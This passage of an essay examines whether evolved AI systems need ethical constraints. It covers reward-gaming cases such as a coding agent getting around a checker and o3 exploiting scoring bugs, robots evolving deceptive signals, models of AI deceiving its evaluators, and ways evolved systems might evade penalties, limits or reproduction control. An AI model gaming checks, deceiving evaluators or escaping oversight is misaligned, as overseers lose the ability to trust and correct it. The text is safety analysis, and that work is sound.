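The accounts are good evidence that such things happen, but they can't show how often. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Nobody counted the experiments in which nothing odd happened. Lehman and colleagues believe that surprises probably arise most often because researchers select for something other than what they intended, but this doesn't tell us what share of experiments produce a surprise. Ordinary research papers don't help much either, because they usually describe only the final, successful experiments.

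Evolution guided by language models has the same problem. AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited loopholes in its evaluators. *Darwin Godel Machine* describes a coding agent that raised its score by getting around a checker instead of fixing the fault the checker was meant to detect. The agents in that system can't edit the selection rules, but they can still manipulate the score if a checker relies on code or output they control. Fixed selection rules likewise didn't help once a program had deleted the answer files.

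A language model could make exploits more or less likely. Random mutation finds loopholes only by chance, while a model trained on a lot of code and many tests might write an exploit in one attempt, especially if its prompt includes the checker. But a user can also explain to the model what the score is for, which is impossible with random mutation. The reported cases don't show which effect is stronger.

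### Cooperation and betrayal in a game

Evolved strategies can also cooperate with or exploit one another. Researchers often study this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *Background to Axelrod's Tournament*, from the documentation for the Axelrod software library for studying the game, gives the standard payoffs. Both players get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 point if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other player gets nothing. A player therefore scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both players score more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

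The political scientist Robert Axelrod held two tournaments in which people submitted strategies for playing the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Tit for tat, which cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's previous move, won both. Axelrod (1987), in *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, used a genetic algorithm to evolve strategies instead. Each strategy was a string of 70 letters. Sixty-four gave its response to each possible history of the last three rounds, and six gave an imaginary history to start from.

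There are about 10^21 such strings. Each run had 20 strategies and lasted 50 generations, so it tried about 1,000 of them. The strategies played against eight entries from the second tournament. Together, a strategy's results against these eight predicted almost exactly how well it would do against the whole field.

In most of Axelrod's 40 runs, the median strategy behaved very much like tit for tat and did about as well. In the other 11, it did substantially better by defecting on the first move, and sometimes on the second, and using the response to identify one opponent that it could exploit. It then returned to mutual cooperation with most of the others. None of the strategies that people had submitted could do this.

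Axelrod did not consider these strategies better than tit for tat in general. They had evolved against eight fixed opponents and would probably do worse against others. If successful strategies could displace less successful ones, the exploited opponent would become rarer and the exploiters would lose their advantage.

In ten more runs, the evolving strategies played one another. Cooperation fell at first because the random strategies mostly ignored what the other player did, and the best reply to such a player is to defect. After about 10 to 20 generations, strategies that returned cooperation began to spread, and average scores recovered.

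Cooperation can start to spread from just two players using tit for tat, provided that they meet repeatedly and can respond to what the other did. Axelrod's games lasted 151 moves. With the standard payoffs, two players using tit for tat earn 453 points each, while two that always defect earn 151 each. When tit for tat meets a constant defector, it gets 150 points and the defector gets 155. In a population of 20, a single tit-for-tat player among defectors averages 150 points per game, slightly less than the defectors' 151.2. Two tit-for-tat players in the same population average 166, while the defectors average 151.4.

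### Helping relatives

Helping can also evolve without any memory of past behavior, if the benefits tend to go to individuals with the same genes as the helper. The biologist W. D. Hamilton gave the condition in 1964. Helping becomes more common when

rb > c,

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to those it helps, and r is how closely related they are. Cost and benefit are both measured in fitness. In a group of clones and unrelated individuals, r is the average share of the benefit that goes to copies of the helper.

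*A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) tested the rule on simulated robots in groups of eight. The robots earned points by pushing food items to a white wall. One output of each robot's neural network determined whether the robot kept the reward for an item or split it equally among the other seven.

The researchers set the relatedness within a group by cloning robots. If a group of eight has seven copies of one robot and one unrelated robot, six of each copy's seven companions are also copies, and the unrelated robot has no relatives. The average relatedness is then 7/8 × 6/7 = 0.75.

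Suppose a robot loses 1 point by sharing an item and the others gain 4 points in total. In this group, rb is 0.75 × 4 = 3, which is more than the 1 point lost, so sharing should spread. If all eight robots were unrelated, rb would be zero and sharing should die out.

Waibel and colleagues tested five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit. For each of the 25 combinations, they evolved 20 populations of 1,600 robots for 500 generations. Sharing became common whenever r was greater than c/b and rare whenever it was smaller, as Hamilton's condition predicts. When the two were equal, the robots still shared about half their food on average, as they had at the start.

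In the test where helping required the smallest sacrifice, the other robots gained 100 times as much as the helper gave up. Robots with relatives in their group shared most of their food, but unrelated robots kept almost all of it. Selection removed generosity when the benefits went to competitors, even if the sacrifice was very small.

This is strong evidence because the researchers controlled the costs, benefits and relatedness exactly, which is rarely possible with animals. But the robots couldn't remember earlier encounters or choose whom to help, so they couldn't evolve the kind of reciprocity that evolved in Axelrod's game. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* reports a similar result for pairs of robots without memory. Clones often helped each other, while unrelated robots helped less often than they would have by accident.

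*Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) describes an experiment that separates cooperation, which benefits both the helper and those it helps, from altruism, in which the helper loses something. Ten robots pushed tokens toward a wall. A small token gave one point to the robot that pushed it. A large token needed at least two robots and gave one point to every member of the group.

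When there were only large tokens, robots in all 20 populations evolved to work together to push them. When there were also small tokens, unrelated robots specialized in pushing those, while groups of clones mostly pushed the large ones. A large token was worth ten times as much to the group as a small one, but it was harder to move and gave each robot pushing it no more than a small token would.

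### Misleading signals

In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (2007), Floreano, Mitri and colleagues placed ten robots at a time in an arena with a food source and a poison source. Both sources gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range. Robots gained points for time spent at the food and lost points for time at the poison. They could also give off blue light, which other robots could see. Only eight robots could feed at once, so a robot that drew others to the food risked losing its place.

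Each population had 100 groups of ten and evolved for 500 generations, starting from random networks. The robots in a group were either clones or unrelated. The parents of the next generation were either the best individuals or all the robots from the best groups. The researchers ran each combination 20 times and compared the results with those of similar populations whose blue lights were disabled.

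| Robots in each group | Selection | Signals that evolved | Effect of having lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Best groups | Useful | Groups did better |
| Clones | Best individuals | Useful | Groups did better |
| Unrelated | Best groups | Useful | Groups did better |
| Unrelated | Best individuals | Misleading | Groups did worse |

Some populations evolved signals that were useful but worse than the alternative. When clones evolved under group selection, 12 of the 20 populations signaled mainly near the food and the other eight mainly near the poison. Those that signaled near the food scored higher, averaging about 260 points against 197. But no population switched systems in the last 200 generations, because changing only the signal or only the response would have made the signals useless.

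Misleading signals evolved only when the robots were unrelated and selection acted on individuals. These robots tended to light up when they were away from the food, yet in 17 of the 20 populations other robots still tended to approach blue light. Floreano and colleagues suggest that early robots lit up at random, and that the area around the food was brighter because robots gathered there. Approaching blue light therefore helped robots find food, and once most robots did so, a robot could reduce competition at the food by lighting up somewhere else.

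All four treatments used the same arena, robots and points for food. Selection produced helpful or misleading signals depending on whether the senders, or their genes, shared in the benefits. Unrelated robots also evolved useful signals when their reproduction depended on the group's success.

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, studied the competitive case in more detail. They again evolved 100 groups of ten unrelated robots for 500 generations, selecting the best individuals, and repeated this 20 times. Around generation 16, the robots' light revealed the most about where the food was. After that, robots that lit up near the food attracted competitors and left fewer descendants. By about generation 50, robots were much less likely to light up near the food than near the poison.

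The robots never completely stopped giving information away. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of them never lit up near the food, but 11.2% lit up more than half the time they were there. As the light became less informative, robots responded to it less, so lighting up near the food did a robot less harm and selection against it weakened. Mutation then kept some of the behavior in the population.

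Floreano and colleagues call the misleading signals "deceptive", as biologists often do when a signal benefits the sender by prompting a response that harms the receiver. The word describes the signals' effects and does not imply that the robots meant to mislead.

The robots' networks were too simple for intentional deception to be plausible. Each had ten inputs connected directly to three outputs by 30 weights. Two outputs drove the wheels, and the third turned the light on whenever its weighted sum was above zero. A positive weight on red light and a strongly negative weight on the food sensor would be enough to keep the light on in most places and turn it off at the food. The robots' only memory was a trace of having touched food or poison, which lost half its strength in about 0.7 seconds. They couldn't represent what another robot believed. Tierra's parasites also exploited their neighbors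 without this ability. Much larger systems may have it, so these experiments can't show whether such systems would deceive intentionally.

### When a behavior stops paying

Evolved robots can also lose a useful behavior that no one selected against. Floreano and Keller describe experiments in which predator robots evolved to catch prey robots that were evolving to escape. In one population, the predators became so good at this that they usually caught their prey before reaching a wall. They then lost the ability to avoid walls, because mutations that damaged it no longer lowered their scores much. When the prey later changed tactics, the predators evolved to back against a wall and wait.

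Cooperation can disappear when it no longer benefits the organisms that cooperate, but it doesn't always. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment with Aevol, another system of digital organisms, which could secrete a molecule that helped their neighbors. The researchers kept the burden of producing the molecule low until secretion evolved, and then increased it. Most populations quickly lost all their secretion genes.

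A few populations kept their secretion genes, even when the researchers repeated many times, from the same starting point, the stage in which secretion reduced an organism's chances of reproducing. In those populations, the secretion genes often overlapped with genes needed for metabolism. A mutation that stopped secretion was therefore likely to damage metabolism too, so the organisms that kept helping their neighbors left more descendants than most of those that stopped.

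## Whether evolved systems would need ethical constraints

Most of the Aevol populations stopped helping their neighbors once helping became costly. People therefore can't rely on selection to preserve good behavior toward others, and the argument for putting ethical constraints on evolved systems generalizes this point. It has five premises:

1. Selection favors whatever raises the score.
2. The score leaves out much that matters to people.
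3. A system can score well in testing and act differently in new conditions.
4. People often can't tell from an evolved program's code what it will do.
5. A capable system that acts against people's interests could do serious harm.

If all five are true, people need to impose limits that selection won't supply.

The first three premises have good experimental support, at least for simple systems. Unrelated robots kept almost all their food even when they would have lost very little by sharing. When Sims scored his creatures on speed, evolution produced towers that fell over. Ofria's digital organisms stopped copying themselves in the test and copied quickly everywhere else. But the second premise isn't true of every problem. If the task is to fit a formula to a set of measurements, accuracy on new measurements may be nearly all that anyone cares about.

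The fourth premise is true less often than the size of evolved programs suggests. Most of the code in a bloated program has no effect on its output, and a programmer may be able to read the rest once software removes it. A generally intelligent program would probably be far too large to read, but that would be a problem whatever method people used to produce it.

The fifth premise is an extrapolation, since no evolved program has been able to plan anything harmful. But Feldt's aircraft controller showed that a program can be dangerous without being intelligent.

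### Circuits and formulas

Most of what genetic programming produces today needs only ordinary engineering checks. An evolved filter does nothing until someone builds it, and an engineer can test the design in a second simulator, then build one and measure it. A company can run a new scheduling formula alongside the old one before switching. Neither will rewrite itself afterwards.

The way people use such a program can still raise ethical questions. If a hospital used Forsyth's evolved rule for predicting survival to decide who got intensive care, patients would need some protection, such as a doctor's review of each decision. They would need the same protection if a statistician had written the rule.

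Stronger constraints make sense for a system that acts on its own for long periods, keeps changing after its release or copies itself. Few evolved systems do any of these things. *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* notes that many artificial-life experiments build in copying as a shortcut. According to *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, a separate algorithm copies and mutates the networks in neuroevolution. Evolution stops when the experimenter stops that algorithm. Tierra's programs did copy themselves, but only inside a simulated computer.

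### Selfish machines or domesticated ones?

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that evolution could shape AI systems even if nobody runs an evolutionary search. Natural selection needs only the three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems can meet all three if developers build many different systems, use old versions to make new ones and copy whatever succeeds.

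Hendrycks expects this process to favor systems with weak moral limits. One company might tell its AI agent never to break the law, while a less responsible company tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it will sometimes do better. If the two kinds start out equally common and the less constrained kind leaves 1% more copies in each generation, it will make up 99% of the population after about 460 generations. Hendrycks points out that several AI generations could eventually pass within minutes.

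The outcome depends heavily on enforcement. By the same arithmetic, if regulators caught and removed 2% of the less constrained agents in each generation, those agents would die out at about the same rate.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behavior that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. He says an AI system that automates someone's job is often behaving selfishly, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies the term to systems that help people develop AI that is more intelligent but harder to understand. It's easier to show that selection will favor selfishness in this broad sense than to show that selection will produce systems that seize power.

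Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that Lewontin's conditions leave out who does the selecting. Breeders have selected many kinds of dog for meekness and obedience, often by killing aggressive dogs or preventing them from breeding. This meets all three conditions but produces nearly the opposite of selfishness. People also decide which AI systems to develop and release, so Boudry and Friederich think domestication is a better comparison than evolution in the wild. They expect developers to try to weed out systems that show signs of selfishness or deceit.

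Competition doesn't have to undermine this. Air travel became much safer in a competitive market, because passengers wanted safety, regulators demanded it and airlines lost business after accidents. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate, since it has far more uses and even its makers don't fully understand it. They also warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe", because an army could breed AI systems to be as lethal as possible. They agree with Hendrycks that the danger would be grave if AI systems were to "go feral", copying themselves and competing without human supervision.

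The signaling experiments support Boudry and Friederich's main point, because the same robots evolved useful or misleading signals depending on how the researchers grouped them and chose the parents. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* stresses that such experiments model artificial selection, not natural selection. But the results of artificial selection also make domestication less reassuring. In most of the experiments that produced exploits, researchers chose the score and had full control over reproduction, yet they still got traits they hadn't chosen. A dog breeder who spends time with the dogs may notice a bad temper that no test covers, but someone breeding thousands of programs an hour sees mostly numbers.

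In a 2026 paper on "evolvable AI", the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguished "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody does. Boudry agreed with the distinction in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) but thought the ecosystem scenario was further off than they suggested.

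Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) say in *Reply to Boudry* that breeding can go wrong too, because people will have to judge complex systems by their behavior, and tests may miss rare disasters. If a system fails catastrophically once in a million tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has a 99% chance of showing no catastrophic failure. Testers would need about three million tasks without a failure to be 95% confident that the true failure rate was below one in a million.

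They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or by breaking into other computers. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce this copying. Selection can't act on identical copies, so an ecosystem scenario would also need inherited differences and enough time for them to matter before people removed the copies. The experiments make that scenario easier to imagine but don't show that it is close.

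### Deceiving the breeder

Boudry and Friederich find it close to circular to argue that selection could produce systems that fool the people doing the selecting, because a system that hides its selfish aims must already have them. Deception could build up by natural selection only if each generation became slightly more selfish without prompting the designers to select against it. Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect this.

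Ofria's organisms are a small counterexample to part of this reply, because they evolved to get past his test without having any aims to hide. The example also partly supports Boudry and Friederich, because Ofria noticed the rise in copying rates and eventually fixed the test. It is unclear whether people would notice in time with a much more capable system.

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, studies AI systems that design their own successors. People can't control the designs, but they decide how much computing each system's descendants receive, and this amount is the system's fitness. Fitness doesn't have to rise over time, because a system may design worse successors. Harris proves that fitness approaches the highest reachable value if it has an upper limit and every system has a fixed minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy, which only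 produces copies of itself.

In Harris's model, if systems can gain fitness by deceiving their evaluators, evolution selects for both ability and deception. Suppose an honest system does 8 points' worth of useful work, while another does 7 points' worth and gains 3 more by making its work look better than it is. The second system gets 10 points and has more descendants, although it is less useful.

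Harris suggests basing reproduction on an objective measure, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgment. Systems could then no longer gain by flattering or misleading a judge, but they could still exploit the measure. The aircraft simulator was objective, and it gave the worst landings a perfect score. The model leaves out how AI systems might communicate with each other or adapt to how people behave, so it may understate the problem.

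### Robots that reproduce

Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Evolution*, consider physical robots that reproduce. A new robot's digital "genes" would specify its body and controller, and an automated facility would print some parts, fetch others, such as batteries and sensors, and assemble them. Engineers would design the process that generates the robots' designs instead of designing the robots directly.

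Eiben and colleagues describe three risks. The robots could multiply until they used up local space, energy or materials. They could evolve harmful ways of doing their assigned task, for example by dismantling houses for the stone. Or they could become so much better than people at making decisions that people lost much of their independence, even if the robots treated them well.

The first two risks don't require human-level intelligence, since locusts do enormous damage without it. However, the robots would have to reproduce in large numbers outside a laboratory, which is a difficult engineering problem. *Real-World Robot Evolution* says that the great majority of work in evolutionary robotics has taken place in simulation. In 2021 Eiben and colleagues expected the first robots that could reproduce and evolve at least partly on their own to appear within a decade.

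### Could moral behavior evolve by itself?

Some researchers have hoped to evolve moral behavior instead of imposing it. In their 2009 book *Moral Machines*, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen distinguish top-down designs, which give a machine moral principles to apply, from bottom-up ones, which let moral behavior develop through learning or simulated evolution. They think a good system would probably need both. The bottom-up approach is attractive because nobody has written a complete set of moral rules. But someone still has to score the machine's behavior, and the machine can behave badly in ways the score doesn't measure.

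In *Artificial Morality* (1992), the philosopher Peter Danielson set simple programs against one another in the prisoner's dilemma and similar games, rather than scoring their morality directly. He later used genetic programming to evolve players. His programs could take into account how another player would respond before choosing a move. A program that could commit to cooperating with other cooperators did well because it could gain their cooperation in return. But Danielson argued that it was better still to cooperate only when the other player's cooperation depended on it, and to exploit anyone who would cooperate regardless.

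Conditional cooperation is a poor basis for protecting people, who may not always be able to make their own cooperation conditional. Cooperation can evolve unaided, but in these experiments it evolved between artificial systems. The robots that shared food helped other robots, and Axelrod's strategies cooperated with other strategies. Tierra's cooperating programs lived alongside parasites and cheats. No humans took part in the experiments, so nothing in them selected for treating humans well.

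Kin selection would not protect people, because people and programs share no genes. Relatedness (r) in Hamilton's condition is therefore zero, so a program would not evolve to help people if doing so reduced its own fitness. Reciprocity is more promising, since people can withhold things that AI systems need, but it depends on future dealings. With the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs, always cooperating is a best reply to tit for tat only if the chance of another move after each one is at least two-thirds. An AI system that could soon do without people would have much less to lose by defecting.

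*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which AI systems can depend on humans. After certain failures, the systems must be restored before they can reproduce, and human responses affect how many descendants they leave. The model also allows for AI lineages that can restore themselves without human help, and people would have far less bargaining power over those lineages.

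Even a close partnership might not be good for people. Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* describes a speculative proposal by Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg that humans and AI could evolve into a single unit, with humans supplying reproduction and energy and AI handling information. Cattle have a similar partnership with us. They have been extremely successful in evolutionary terms, since humans and their livestock now make up more than 96% of the total weight of mammals, but most cattle end up in a slaughterhouse.

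### Is evolution special?

One objection is that systems trained by gradient descent exploit their scores too. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 and other leading models had sometimes raised their scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code. The objection is correct, though limited. The first three premises apply to any method that strongly optimizes an imperfect score, and the last two apply to any large and capable system. A language model with billions of weights is also much harder to read than a typical evolved formula.

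Evolution from random programs has the disadvantage that an evolved program contains no information about people unless its score rewards it, whereas a language model learns a great deal about what people value from human writing. Evolution guided by a language model falls in between, because the model may capture the purpose of a test but selection still rewards edits that cheat on it.

The more important difference is whether the system keeps changing. A trained network's weights stay the same until someone trains it again, so a safety test remains informative while the network is used in similar conditions. A population that keeps evolving can lose a property it had when people tested it. Ordinary AI agents may have this problem too if they update their own memory or code. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) warns that new risks can appear as such agents change, including unsafe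 behavior caused by their accumulated experience. The case for constraints therefore applies to capable systems in general, but evolution makes it harder to keep those constraints working.

### Where to put a constraint

People can constrain evolved systems through the fitness score, fixed limits on actions, control over reproduction, or human approval of each selection. Selection gradually weakens these constraints in different ways.

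The easiest constraint to add is a penalty in the score. Suppose a program loses 10 points for each harmful act the test detects, but the test detects only one in 20. The average penalty is half a point per act, so selection favors any harmful act that gains more than that. It also favors acts that are harder to detect. If any detected harm gave a program the worst possible score, the program couldn't make up the loss with points gained elsewhere, but undetected harm would still go unpenalized. The best evidence that a penalty worked would come from separate tests that played no part in selection. If harm fell in the scored tests but not in the separate ones, the programs would only have evolved to pass the scored tests. Researchers can't keep using a separate test to discard programs, because it then becomes part of selection.

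A fixed limit on actions works best outside the part of the system that evolves. Hardware that capped the braking force would protect a pilot from any controller. Selection can't remove such a limit, but it can favor programs that get around it. A program that can't delete a file may be able to overwrite it with blanks. Limits also tend to lower scores, so a company may loosen them to keep up with its rivals, as in Hendrycks's example. To show that a limit held, operators would need logs that the system couldn't alter and tests in unfamiliar conditions. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, call for independent logs of risky actions, isolated environments for running agents, and shutdown tests planned in advance.

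Engineers could also try to build values into the evolving system itself, but mutation can break them. If each copy has a 0.1% chance of losing a value, only about 37% of lineages will still have it after 1,000 generations, even if losing it brings no benefit. Eiben and colleagues recommend screening every new robot before it leaves the facility. If screening catches 99% of these losses and always misses the rest, only 1% or 2% of the robots will lack the value after 1,000 generations. But if the robots that pass screening without the value also leave 1% more offspring than the others, they will make up more than 90% of the population by then. The screening results would look good throughout because the test can't detect this kind of loss. Only an independent check of the robots' behavior would reveal it.

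Control over reproduction is especially important because it lets people correct a bad score or a broken limit in the next generation. Eiben and colleagues propose that robots should reproduce only in central facilities, where people could cap their numbers and shut the process down. Robots might evolve to escape this control by withholding the data people use to monitor them. They might also evolve to build offspring elsewhere, though Eiben and colleagues think that very unlikely. As an extra safeguard, people could control the supply of an ingredient every robot needs.

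Software is harder to contain because copying it doesn't take a factory. If an escaped program doubled its number of copies every day, it would have more than a billion after 30 days, provided it could find enough computers. This is why Müller and colleagues want human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete", according to their announcement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Such control would be very hard to achieve, and it would also be hard to prove that anyone had achieved it.

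Rana and Singh's proposal is easier to check. They would assess whether a system can create new instances, pass on changes to its memory or code, generate variations, undergo selection among them and reach outside resources such as cloud computers. Developers would record each system's ancestry and give every variant a revocable digital signature. An auditor could then compare the running copies with the records. Finding no unrecorded copies would be good evidence of control on the computers the auditor could search, but little evidence about the rest.

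Human approval of every selection is practical only for small searches. A run at ECJ's default settings scores about 52,000 programs, and reviewing them at a minute each would take one person about 22 working weeks. People could review only the finalists, but selection would already have shaped the whole population by then. Selecting by approval also favors traits that appeal to reviewers. Eiben and colleagues suggest that robots might evolve big eyes or appealing sounds, which could make people reluctant to switch them off. Some people might see evolved robots as a form of life and think it wrong to use the kill switch at all.

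The organizers could test whether human approval was working by hiding designs with known defects among the candidates and counting how many the reviewers rejected. They would have to keep changing the defects and follow up on approved systems after release, because reviewers who catch every familiar fault may still miss a new one.
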